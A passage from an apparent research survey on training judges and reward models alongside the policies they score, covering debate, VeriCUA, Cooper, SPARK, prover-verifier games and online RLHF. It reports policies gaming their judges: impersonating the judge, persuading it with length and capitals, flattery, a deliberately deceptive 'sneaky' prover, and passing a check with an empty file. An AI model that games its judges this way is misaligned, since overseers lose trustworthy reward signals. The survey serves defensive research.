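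Training the judge on correct answers is not enough if the game gives it nothing to learn from. In another version, both agents named a class, the judge saw only the cells, and the first agent's payoff was the judge's score for its class minus the score for the opponent's. When the first agent had a strong claim, the opponent's best move was to name the same class. The payoff was then zero whatever cells they showed, so neither had a reason to choose informative ones. Although the judge trained on the true class throughout, its accuracy on the digits fell to about 58%, slightly below the 60.6% that the frozen judge gets on random cells. Letting the opponent name its class only after all the cells were visible raised the judge's accuracy to 88% in two-turn debates.

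### Google DeepMind's debates with a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues took the opposite approach in their maths debates, which Google DeepMind released in August 2026. They never updated the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They trained one stronger model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both Alice, who solves competition-style problems, and Bob, who critiques her solutions. The judge alone solved about 67% of the validation problems. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

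Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with Bob, the critic, and 72.6% without him. Rewarding Alice directly from the answer key gave 77.3%, so adding Bob closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training on the judge's rewards and training on true ones. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. Without Bob, the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to the truth, and Alice's accuracy fell even as her reward kept rising, whereas with him her accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability is valuable where no answer key exists, because developers would not know when to stop training.

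Without an opponent, Alice learned the crude trick of inserting comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. By 60% of the way through training, she did this in almost every solution. Training against Bob prevented it. Debate's added stability may have come partly from slower learning, though, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained Alice.

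The critic, Bob, could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew long and won on almost all problems because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in such runs. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped the collapse but leave Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limits, Bob used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject solutions for catastrophic flaws.

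In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern with other models. They trained debaters based on Qwen3-30B against a smaller frozen judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The answers became more accurate during training and ended up better than under consultancy. Meanwhile, the judge increasingly rejected correct answers, because the critic had learned to attack everything in harsh, emotional language. In the longer debates, the critic first agreed with a solution and then denounced it in the last turn, when nobody could reply. The results come from a single random seed, but they show that a policy can improve while its frozen judge's judgments get worse.

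### Training the judge or relying on the critic

Kenton and colleagues favor debate over updating the reward model because the policy helps the judge. The same model plays Alice and Bob, so when it learns more mathematics, its critiques can improve along with its solutions. This is a prediction, since the judge did not learn in any of their runs. The researchers who ran the image experiments instead recommend training the judge. The theory behind debate assumes a judge limited only by how much it can compute. If debate beats consultancy only when the judge is untrained, they argue, it may be working for the wrong reason, by compensating for flaws in the judge that training would have removed.

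In both experiments, the policy exploits a frozen judge and an opponent limits the damage. Only the image experimenters then trained the judge, and debate's lead disappeared. Nobody knows whether the same would happen in the maths debates. Bob's capitals and Alice's impersonations are the kind of persuasive cue that a judge learns to ignore when trained on true labels. Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. They suggest that the judge makes the same exploitable errors on many different questions. If so, a fairly small set of checked answers might correct many of those errors.

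Their side experiments also suggest that the frozen judge limited what the critic could achieve. The model that learned to classify solutions well improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade. A more capable critic helps less if the judge does not respond to good arguments, which weakens their case for expecting debate to improve as the policy does.

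But the image game is a poor model of the situation in which debate ought to help most. Its judge lacks evidence, and its debaters can only show cells. In mathematics, the judge has the whole solution but cannot check every step, so an argument that points to the faulty step reduces the checking it has to do. The experimenters make this distinction too, and they do not rule out that larger judges could gain more from debate. They let the agents attach a one-bit signal to each cell as a minimal kind of argument, but it made no clear difference. The scam-video results of Wang and colleagues give some evidence that debate helps. A judge already trained on true labels flagged fewer harmless look-alikes when it could read a debate (4.4% against 6.1%), although its overall accuracy rose by only 0.1 points.

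A direct test would train a language-model judge on correct answers while the debaters are being trained, once with a critic and once without one (consultancy). Radhakrishnan trained the judge but did not run consultancy, and Kenton and colleagues ran consultancy without training the judge.

Training the judge also requires known correct answers. A developer who has them for every question can use them to reward the policy directly, which gave the best accuracy in the DeepMind experiment. *My personal research agenda version 1* concludes that developers can retrain the judge only on tasks with verifiable answers, but they want debate for tasks without them.

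## Verifiers updated on automatically checked outcomes

Automatic checks cover only some of the work that agents do, because somebody has to write a checking program for each task. Many of these programs also reject good answers for trivial reasons. A judge trained on the results of the checks might score attempts that no program covers, or accept correct answers in formats the program can't handle. The systems in this section differ in whether the judge keeps learning while the policy trains against it, and in where the judge's examples of wrong answers come from.

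### VeriCUA

VeriCUA, which Wang and colleagues released in October 2026, judges agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Screenshots often leave out decisive evidence, such as whether a file was saved, so VeriCUA inspects the computer after the agent has finished. It uses two models, a judge and a Probe. The judge reads the task, the agent's actions and its last screenshots, writes three to five criteria for success, and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If any criterion is violated, the agent has failed. If none is violated but some are unresolved, the judge passes those to the Probe, which clicks through the live computer and reports what it finds. The judge can call the Probe at most twice.

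The judge has to learn which inspections are worth making. In one task, the agent had to add notes to every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, prompted to act as the judge, requested a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict. The trained judge had the Probe look for a slide without notes, and finding one was enough to show that the agent had failed the task.

The Probe stays frozen throughout. The judge trains as follows:

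1. A larger model, Kimi-K2.6, judges some finished attempts. Wang and colleagues keep about 1,270 of its transcripts, all with verdicts that match the executable check, and train the judge to imitate them.
2. Four agents, none of them in training, attempt 280 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that has a checking program for each desktop task. The program records success or failure before the Probe touches anything.
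3. The judge verifies each finished attempt once. It cannot try again from the same point, because the Probe's clicks alter the computer and repeating the agent's actions may not restore it.
4. The judge earns a reward that depends on its verdict and on whether it used the Probe.
5. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of the batch and divides by the standard deviation. If the result is positive, everything the judge wrote in that verification becomes more probable, including its criteria.

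| Judge's verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the check | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Contradicts the check | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose the judge has a probability p of being right from the screenshots alone, and r after using the Probe. Its average reward is 1.7p − 0.7 if it answers at once and r − 0.3 if it probes first, so probing is better when r is greater than 1.7p − 0.4. Even if the Probe always led the judge to the right answer, using it would be better only when p was below about 82%. When p is below about 57%, probing is better even if the judge learns nothing, because the penalty for a mistake is smaller after probing. The schedule penalizes accepting a failed attempt and rejecting a successful one equally.

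Wang and colleagues tested the judge on new attempts at desktop tasks, and on mobile and web tasks it had never trained on. All of these tasks have automatic checks, so the test covers new applications but not work that can't be checked automatically. The table gives the percentage of the judge's verdicts that agreed with the check.

| Judge | Desktop | Mobile | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted with examples | 81.4 | 66.3 | 58.5 |
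| 4-billion-parameter model, untrained | 73.7 | 73.5 | 61.5 |
| The same model, trained | 82.0 | 77.5 | 62.8 |
| 1-billion-parameter model, untrained | 52.3 | 58.8 | 40.5 |
| The same model, trained | 77.1 | 75.5 | 62.3 |

Imitation accounted for most of the larger judge's gain on desktop tasks, raising its score from 73.7% to 79.4%. Reinforcement learning added the remaining 2.6 points. The larger judge also gained just over one point on the web test, but that test used only 100 attempts, so the gain is weak evidence of improvement.

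Wang and colleagues froze the judge and used its verdicts as the reward for training an agent. The agent trained on 206 tasks, and they tested it on those and on 74 others that each involved several applications. Before training, it solved 123 of the 280 tasks at least once in four tries. It solved 128 after training on an untrained judge's verdicts, and 132 after training on the trained judge's verdicts. A difference of four tasks between two training runs is weak evidence that the better judge produced a better agent. No agent was trained directly on the executable check, so the experiment does not show how much a perfect judge would have helped.

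The verdicts from those two runs are more informative. The trained judge agreed with the check 81.4% of the time and the untrained one 77.8%. The false-negative rate (the share of successful attempts that the judge rejected) fell from 10.0% to 4.6%. Wang and colleagues give no rate for false positives, the accepted failures that reward hacking exploits, but their figures set a lower bound on how often these occurred. The trained judge disagreed with the check on 18.6% of attempts. Rejected successes can account for at most 4.6 percentage points of that and unresolved verdicts for another 0.4, so the judge accepted a failure in at least 13.6% of all attempts. The same calculation for the untrained judge gives at least 10.3%, so training may not have reduced this kind of error.

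The trained judge's lead in agreement shrank from 4.2 points in the first half of the agent's training to 3.2 in the second, which might be an early sign of the judge going out of date. VeriCUA shows that training on automatic checks can improve a judge, but it did not test whether continuing to update that judge during the agent's training would help.

### Cooper

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained the judge and the policy in the same loop. Their policies solve mathematics problems with known answers, so a program called Math-Verify can extract a final answer and compare it with the known one. Math-Verify rarely accepts wrong answers but often rejects correct ones. On a benchmark of 1,098 answers, 549 of them correct, it accepted 360, of which 345 (96%) were correct. It rejected the other 204 correct answers, mostly because it could not find or parse the result.

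The judge is a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that reads the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution. Before the loop starts, it trains on 58,700 solutions that received the same label from Math-Verify and a language model. After this initial training, it scored 89.4% on the benchmark, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify.

In each step of the loop, the policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, the judge scores them, and the policy trains on the scores. The judge then trains on one pair of solutions, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The better solution is drawn at random from those that Math-Verify accepted. The worse one is a copy that a helper model has rewritten so that its reasoning ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify accepts the copy, the helper tries again, and if no valid pair results, the judge skips the problem.

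This design chooses positive examples using the checker's acceptances, which are dependable. The evidence for the negative examples is weaker than Hong and colleagues suggest. They cite the checker's high precision here too, but precision measures how often accepted answers are correct, and 28% of the answers the checker rejected on the benchmark were also correct. Such mistakes are presumably rarer in this design because it starts from an accepted solution and asks for an error.

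They compared the co-trained judge with a frozen copy and with Math-Verify as the only reward. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of the policy's reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen judge | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Co-trained judge | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(For Qwen with the frozen judge, *Cooper* prints an average of 38.91%, but the five scores in that row average 29.17%.)

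With the frozen judge, the policy's reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 of training, while its accuracy on test problems collapsed. With the co-trained judge, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. Yet the co-trained judge's benchmark accuracy stayed within half a point of 89.7%, so the benchmark showed almost no difference between the two judges. A fixed benchmark contains few of the answers that a policy learns to produce to exploit a particular judge, so a high score is poor evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

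It is less obvious why the updates worked, since the judge never trains on the policy's own wrong answers. They may have worked because the rewritten copy keeps the style of the original. If the policy has picked up a phrase that the judge overrates, the phrase may appear in both solutions of a pair, and the judge then has to use something else to tell them apart. Hong and colleagues did not test this explanation or try the policy's high-scoring mistakes as negative examples.

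The simple Math-Verify rule alone scored only about half a point below the co-trained judge on each model. Where every problem has a reference answer, the main benefit of co-training was to make a learned judge safe to use.

### SPARK

*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model as both policy and judge. The model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt earns 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. Most training methods would then discard the attempts, but SPARK reuses them as training exercises in which the same model must decide whether an attempt is correct, choose the better of two, or find and repair a mistake. The labels come from the answer key, and the examples include the current policy's own errors, which Cooper's judge is never trained on.

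In Liu and colleagues' training, the policy's reward always comes from the answer key, so the judge's accuracy can affect the policy only through the parameters the two roles share. This differs from the feedback loop they describe, in which a more accurate judge provides better rewards, which produce a better policy. Because the policy earns no reward by fooling the judge, the experiment cannot show how well such a judge resists reward hacking.

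SPARK's results do show that recycled attempts can teach judging. Before this training, the text model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 45.3% on average across a benchmark of judging skill and that benchmark's mathematics portion. Training it only to solve problems left it at 44.4%. Training it on solving and judging together, without SPARK's fresh attempts and repair exercise, gave 46.0%, and the full method gave 57.3%. For a related model that also reads images, however, training only to solve problems raised the judging score from 42.0% to 50.0%. SPARK brought it to 54.1%.

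Liu and colleagues also had models check their own answers and revise those they judged wrong. The untrained image model's average accuracy on mathematics fell from 49.1% to 39.9%, because it often rejected correct answers and replaced them. After ordinary policy training, the same procedure raised accuracy slightly, from 55.2% to 56.6%. SPARK reached 58.8%, but that figure appears to include self-revision, so its lead over ordinary training should be measured from 56.6%, which makes it 2.2 points rather than 3.6.

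### Provers that try to deceive

Before any of these systems, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of training a verifier together with a policy in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. A powerful prover sends a message to persuade a weaker verifier of an answer, whether or not the answer is right, while the verifier trains on correct labels. On two small algorithmic tasks, the verifier learned to extract reliable information from an untrusted prover. It kept working even when the researchers froze it and optimised messages directly to convince it.

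Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models and grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. In each round of training, a small verifier first learns to predict whether solutions are correct, using labels from the answer key. A "helpful" prover then earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover earns it for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. In the next round, the verifier trains on solutions from these provers. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People checking solutions under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful prover's work, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Training for legibility left the helpful prover less accurate than a model trained only to get answers right.

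The sneaky prover searches for wrong answers that the current verifier overrates. Cooper's helper model does not do this, because it is never given the judge's scores. VeriCUA, Cooper and SPARK keep the correctness labels but drop the sneaky prover. Later work suggests that a policy can find a judge's weaknesses without being told to deceive. The policies in Cooper were trained only to earn high scores from a frozen judge, as was Alice in the mathematics debates of Kenton and colleagues, and each learned to exploit its judge.

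### How quickly a judge goes out of date

A judge may become less accurate simply because newer models write different answers, even if nobody is trying to fool it. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this on olympiad-style mathematics problems in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*. They divided nine models into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one. For each problem, they paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so that a judge could not choose by recognising the model. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the correct answer in both orders, which would happen a quarter of the time if it guessed independently each time.

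They trained one set of judges on about 70,000 pairs from the older models and another on as many pairs from the newer ones, with the same questions in both sets. These are the results for their largest judge, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-24B, under one of three training methods:

| Judge | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Trained on older answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
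| Trained on newer answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The judge trained on older answers drops 6.2 points on the newer ones. The untrained judge also drops 2.7 points, so the newer models' pairs are probably harder to judge, and outdated training explains only part of the loss. Comparing the two trained judges on the same newer answers measures the effect of outdated training more cleanly, and there the judge retrained on newer answers does 5.9 points better.

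Across three judges and three training methods, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points on newer answers, and retraining raised it by 0.3 to 7.6 points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B, trained by imitation alone, lost 4.1 points on newer answers but gained only 0.3 from retraining. An expanded version of the study, *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026), adds multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Judges lost less on these questions, 0.1 to 1.8 points, and gained 1.3 to 4.4 from retraining.

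A co-trained judge does not start afresh at every update, so what happens when an old judge simply continues training matters more here. Singh and colleagues conclude that continued training nearly removes the advantage of starting from scratch. Their accuracy figures, published with the first version, point the other way. For judges trained on preferences between good and bad explanations, the gains on newer answers were:

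| Judge | Retrained from scratch | Old judge trained further |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +7.0 points | +3.3 points |
| Ministral-8B | +4.3 points | 0.0 points |
| Mistral-24B | +4.4 points | +0.7 points |

Further training recovered less than half of the gain in every case. The comparison is biased in favour of starting from scratch, because those judges were trained for three passes over the newer answers and the continued ones for only one. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a few updates on current answers will keep a judge up to date.

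The study also found that judges do better on questions they have trained on, even when the answers are new. Mistral-24B, trained on newer answers by the method in the first table, scored 81.3% on familiar questions and 71.1% on unfamiliar ones. Training loops often reuse questions, as Cooper's did by making ten passes over the same 10,000 problems. A judge's accuracy inside such a loop may therefore overstate its accuracy on new problems.

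None of the models in the study trained against these judges. Ordinary progress in the policy might cause a loss of a few points, but Cooper's frozen judge failed far more severely once a policy was optimising for its scores.

### Where automatic checks go wrong

A judge trained on the results of an automatic check also learns the check's mistakes. Suppose a programming task has tests for three inputs, and the policy writes code that handles only those three. Before training, the judge might reject this code after reading it. But if every such program is labelled "correct", training teaches the judge to accept them, which makes it worse than it was before training.

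Checks can also be too strict or unreliable. Math-Verify rejects more than a third of correct answers, and a judge trained on all its verdicts would learn to reject unusual formats too. In VeriCUA, the same sequence of actions can succeed on one run and fail on another. Wang and colleagues tested their judges only on attempts that had the same outcome in six repetitions, so the agreement rates exclude the attempts with the least reliable labels. During training, the judge received −1 whenever the checking program failed to return a result, whatever the judge's verdict.

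Most of these labels depend only on the final answer, which can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. If a faulty shortcut reaches the right answer on 70% of the training problems, the judge learns to give it 0.7 and also accepts it on the other 30%. SPARK runs this risk when it includes the model's reasoning in the judging data, because it still labels each attempt only by whether the final answer matched the key. Adding the reasoning raised Liu and colleagues' overall average from 55.3% to 57.1%, but the mathematics benchmarks in that average also score only final answers, so they would not reveal a judge that accepts bad reasoning.

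Cooper's judge may not need to assess the reasoning, because it reads the reference answer and can do well by comparing that with the last line of a solution. Five general-purpose reward models that Hong and colleagues tested without the reference answer scored between 47% and 53% on the same benchmark, where guessing would give 50%. Those models were not trained for this task, so the comparison is not exact. Even so, a judge that depends on a reference answer is of little use on problems that nobody has solved.

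Some policies can also influence the check. A policy that solves mathematics problems cannot alter the answer key, but a computer-use agent works on the same machine that the checking program inspects. If the program looks only for a file with a certain name, an empty file with that name will pass. VeriCUA records the outcome before the Probe acts, forbids the Probe from saving or deleting anything, and instructs the judge not to treat a click on "Save" as proof that the file was saved. These rules prevent the Probe from affecting the label and help protect the judge from misleading evidence, but they do not prevent the agent from affecting the label.

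The danger was small in VeriCUA because the agents that supplied the judge's training examples were not learning, and the agent that did learn got its reward from the judge. The check was then used to audit the judge's verdicts. If a developer instead kept updating the judge on the check's results while the agent trained, an agent that fooled both the judge and the check would be rewarded, and the check's false label would train the judge to accept the same trick again.

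## Reward models refreshed with new human labels

When no program can check the work, developers can ask people which of two answers they prefer. But those preferences cover only answers that somebody has read, and training keeps changing what the policy writes. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): offline, which uses only preferences collected beforehand, and online, in which developers keep collecting preferences during training.

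A reward model refreshed with new human labels is a judge trained alongside the policy it scores. People compare pairs of answers from the current policy, and the developers refit the reward model to these comparisons, usually together with the older ones. The policy then trains on the refitted model's scores before it writes the next answers for people to compare.

The refitting uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into P, the probability that answer A is better than answer B. Solved for the scores, it gives the gap that best fits a set of labels:

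score of A − score of B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose people preferred plain answers to muddled ones in 88% of comparisons. The score gap is then about 2, so the reward model might score plain answers at 2 and muddled ones at 0. The policy has never written a flattering answer, so no label covers one, and the reward model happens to score flattery at 5. By the formula, people should prefer a flattering answer to a plain one 95% of the time, and the policy learns to flatter.

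A reward model trained offline keeps its score of 5 for flattery because no new labels correct it. With online training, people soon compare flattering answers with plain ones. If they prefer the plain answer 75% of the time, the best fit scores flattery ln 3, or about 1.1, below it, so the score for flattery drops from 5 to 0.9. But if people enjoy the flattery and choose it 95% of the time, the new labels leave its score at 5.

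### From video clips to weekly retraining

Christiano and colleagues used this loop in 2017 to train policies for Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and spent three to five seconds on each pair. To test whether the timing of the labels mattered, the researchers also ran a version that collected all of them at the start, with a program replacing the contractors and comparing clips by their true game score. In Pong, the reward model sometimes learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and the resulting policy learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly.

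"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula for careless labellers by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Suppose the reward model scores one clip 6 points above another and the person picks the lower one. Under the plain formula, the loss is 6.0, and that single label has a large effect on the scores. With the adjustment, the loss is about 2.95. The adjustment protects the model against random slips, but not against a mistake that most labellers share.

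Anthropic applied the loop to language assistants in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had noticed that their reward models were least reliable for high-scoring answers, probably because the training data contained few of them. A policy trained to score highly writes many such answers. So roughly once a week they had crowdworkers compare answers from their newest policies, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so they showed the crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

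They trained two policies with identical settings to check that the gain came from the newer answers and not from extra data. One relied on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. The other relied on a mixture of the same total size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the early models, models that wrote several answers and kept the one a reward model scored highest, and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy that relied on the mixture.

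Judging also became harder as the policies improved. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between early answers, 70% of those from the second group and 67% of those from the weekly policies. Good answers differ less from each other, so a reward model can lose accuracy even when its training data keeps up with the policy.

### Google DeepMind's four schedules

Weekly retraining does not settle how often the labels need refreshing. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared four schedules at Google DeepMind. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the training prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics and other everyday uses. Each label was a choice between two answers, and labels arrived in batches of 64.

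| Schedule | Answers that receive labels | Updates to the reward model and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Written by the starting policy | Once, after all the labels have arrived |
| Periodic | Written by the most recently retrained policy | Every 25,600 labels, starting afresh each time with all the labels so far |
| Online | Written by the current policy, in randomly chosen pairs | Small updates after every 64 labels |
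| Exploration-guided | Written by the current policy, in pairs chosen to be informative | Small updates after every 64 labels |

Each result is a win rate, the average probability that the labeller would prefer the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's on 1,000 new prompts. All three alternatives beat the offline schedule. The exploration-guided one did best, and with fewer than 20,000 labels it matched the offline schedule's result with 200,000. At 20,000 labels the periodic schedule has not finished its first period, so every answer labelled under it comes from the starting policy.

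Earlier online methods improve for a while and then rapidly get worse, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". Developers can return to a version saved before the collapse or slow the learning down, but both remedies gave a worse final policy. Asghari and colleagues found that adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the policy's update signals worked. Without the nudge, the signal for the first answer in a pair is the reward model's estimate of the probability that it would win, minus one half. If that probability is 0.88, the update strengthens the first answer by 0.38 and weakens the second by the same amount. Adding a nudge of 0.02 to both signals changes them to +0.40 and −0.36.

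The nudge slightly reinforces every answer in the update, including the losing ones. This may help because making an answer less likely makes other text more likely, possibly text that the policy has never written and nobody has labelled. Each word in the sampled answers was among the five most likely at that point, so reinforcing all the answers keeps probability on ordinary text. The collapse happened while the reward model was receiving fresh labels for every batch, so fresh labels were not enough to keep the training stable.

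To choose which pair of answers to have labelled, the exploration-guided schedule has the policy write sixteen answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 small extra networks attached, which add less than 5% to its size, and each one estimates which answer in a pair would win. The labeller receives the pair on which those estimates vary most. For example, when a prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" shows which reading is right, while a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would reveal almost nothing.

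This method selects answers for human labeling when the networks' predictions differ, so it doesn't prioritize a kind of answer that all 100 overrate. Christiano and colleagues chose queries in a similar way with three networks and found that on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that a plausible rule for exploring can waste labels for a very long time. Its example has one good answer and two equally bad ones. The rule favours answers whose quality is uncertain relative to the good one, so the policy keeps writing the two bad answers. Both answers in each comparison come from that policy, so people compare the bad answers with each other, and the labels never show that the good one is better. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays far from the best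 policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the penalty for moving away from the starting model shrinks. To fix this, Li and Yan compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy.

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels under their method would match one billion offline labels. They got this figure by fitting a curve with two adjustable parameters to each method's win rates and extending both curves. Their training set had 200,000 prompts with one label each, so the projection extends to five times as many labels as they had for their method and 5,000 times as many for the offline one. A slightly different curve could give a very different ratio. They measured the tenfold gain, but it combines the effects of newer answers, the nudge and better-chosen pairs.

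### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues studied a slower loop and looked directly for reward hacking. Their policy was a small language model with 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each of the four rounds collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They varied three parts of the procedure:

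- **Which labels to use.** The new reward model can learn from the latest round only, from all rounds together, or from a sample that draws equally on every round and stays the same size.
- **Which reward model to use.** The policy can train on the newest one alone, on the average or minimum of all the scores so far, or on a single model made by averaging the parameters of the old ones.
- **Where the policy starts.** It can return to the original model each round, continue from the last round's policy, or start from a blend of earlier ones.

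Keeping all the labels and returning to the original policy each time worked best. With the first round's reward model, the policy's true score collapsed below zero once its answers had moved far enough from the original model's. By the fourth round, policies that returned to the original model stayed above zero at the same distance, whichever labels they used. ("True" here means the score from the model that supplied the labels.)

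Keeping every label probably helps mostly because it gives the reward model more data. By the fourth round, a reward model trained on all the labels has four times as many comparisons as one trained on only the latest round. The equal sample has the same variety of answers as the full set but no more labels than the latest round, and it did only slightly better than the latest round alone. Old comparisons also stay relevant in this design, because a policy that restarts from the original model writes the old kinds of answer again before it reaches new ones. Keeping them requires no extra human work, but the reward model takes longer to train.

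Combining reward models made little difference when they were small. By the fourth round, averaging the scores of the 160-million-parameter models or taking the lowest score gave results close to those from keeping all the labels.

The policy's starting point mattered more. Policies that continued from the previous round could not recover once they had learned to exploit a reward model, even though the next reward model had labels on exactly those answers. Long training had made their answers too uniform, so they rarely produced anything better for the new reward model to reinforce. Blending the old policies helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

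Asghari and colleagues never reset their online policy to its starting point, and it kept improving. The results may differ because of how far each policy could move before new labels arrived. Asghari and colleagues updated their policy twice per batch of 64 labels, while Wolf and colleagues trained theirs for thousands of steps against a fixed reward model. The two studies also used different training algorithms and very different model sizes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

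Some reward hacking remained after four rounds under every combination. The gap between the reward model's score and the true score narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third. The reward model is frozen within a round, and the gap widened again whenever the policy moved well beyond the labeled answers.

More rounds might not close the gap. Wolf and colleagues describe an ideal end point at which refitting the reward model no longer changes it, even after a policy has trained against it and people have labelled the policy's new answers. An existing theorem guarantees steady progress towards such a point if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in what the policy writes. Reinforcement learning often violates this condition, because a slight change in the scores can make a completely different kind of answer score highest.

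### When a larger model plays the human

Both studies used a reward model in place of human labellers during training. Asghari and colleagues used one based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had learned from real human preferences, and Wolf and colleagues used one with 7 billion parameters. Both groups argue that a labeller much larger than the judge is a reasonable substitute because human preferences, like the larger model's, are too complex for the judge to represent fully.

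Using a Gemini-based model in place of human labellers allows many experiments to be run cheaply, and it isolates the problem of labels that no longer match the policy's answers. The results on that problem are convincing. But the same model also measures success, so its judgments count as correct by definition. If it overrates confident answers, a policy that learns to sound confident gets both better labels and a higher win rate. Neither experiment could detect a policy that fools its labeller, which is the main danger when people's verdicts are sometimes wrong. Detecting it would require testing the policy on held-out questions with known answers.

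Simulated labels are also easier to learn from. In the DeepMind study, the labeller's choices come from the Bradley–Terry formula, which the reward model also fits, whereas real people may be inconsistent in ways the formula cannot express. Christiano and colleagues tested both kinds of label and found that, on most of their Atari games, human labels worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often only matched a set of simulated labels 40% smaller. Those labels concerned short clips of video games, so the gap could be larger or smaller for long written answers.

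*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of a Meta model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, trained annotators compare responses in recent conversations. The team trains new reward models on the annotators' choices, then uses those models' scores to train a new chat model. It first removes pairs of responses that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward models cannot learn to favour those features.

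After the public launch, Meta tested every new version for a week on randomly selected users. Seven of eight versions increased how many people used the characters and how much they used them. The exception was version 12, whose policy had exploited the reward model even though Meta had refreshed it for that cycle. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, it did so only 43.7% of the time. Among real users, use per person fell by 2.9%.

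Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning, and the next three versions did better. The user tests revealed the failure because they did not depend on the reward model. But they measure engagement, and a chatbot can be engaging without being truthful. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to choose honest answers, but still did not expect human feedback to be the best way to make models honest.

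### What labels cost and how often they arrive

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each. For each label, a contractor only had to watch two short clips. For expert work, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to teach and grade models. If such a lawyer needs fifteen minutes to compare two draft contracts, each label costs $100. At that price, 200,000 labels would cost $20 million and 20,000 would cost $2 million, so a tenfold gain in efficiency could determine whether a company collects expert labels.

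AI companies spend a lot on human work for training and evaluating models. Mercor, which hires professionals to produce training data and evaluate models, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models. It pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. These figures come from a financial document obtained by The Information and reported by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Both sums cover more than preference labels, so we can't tell from them what any company spends on keeping a judge up to date.

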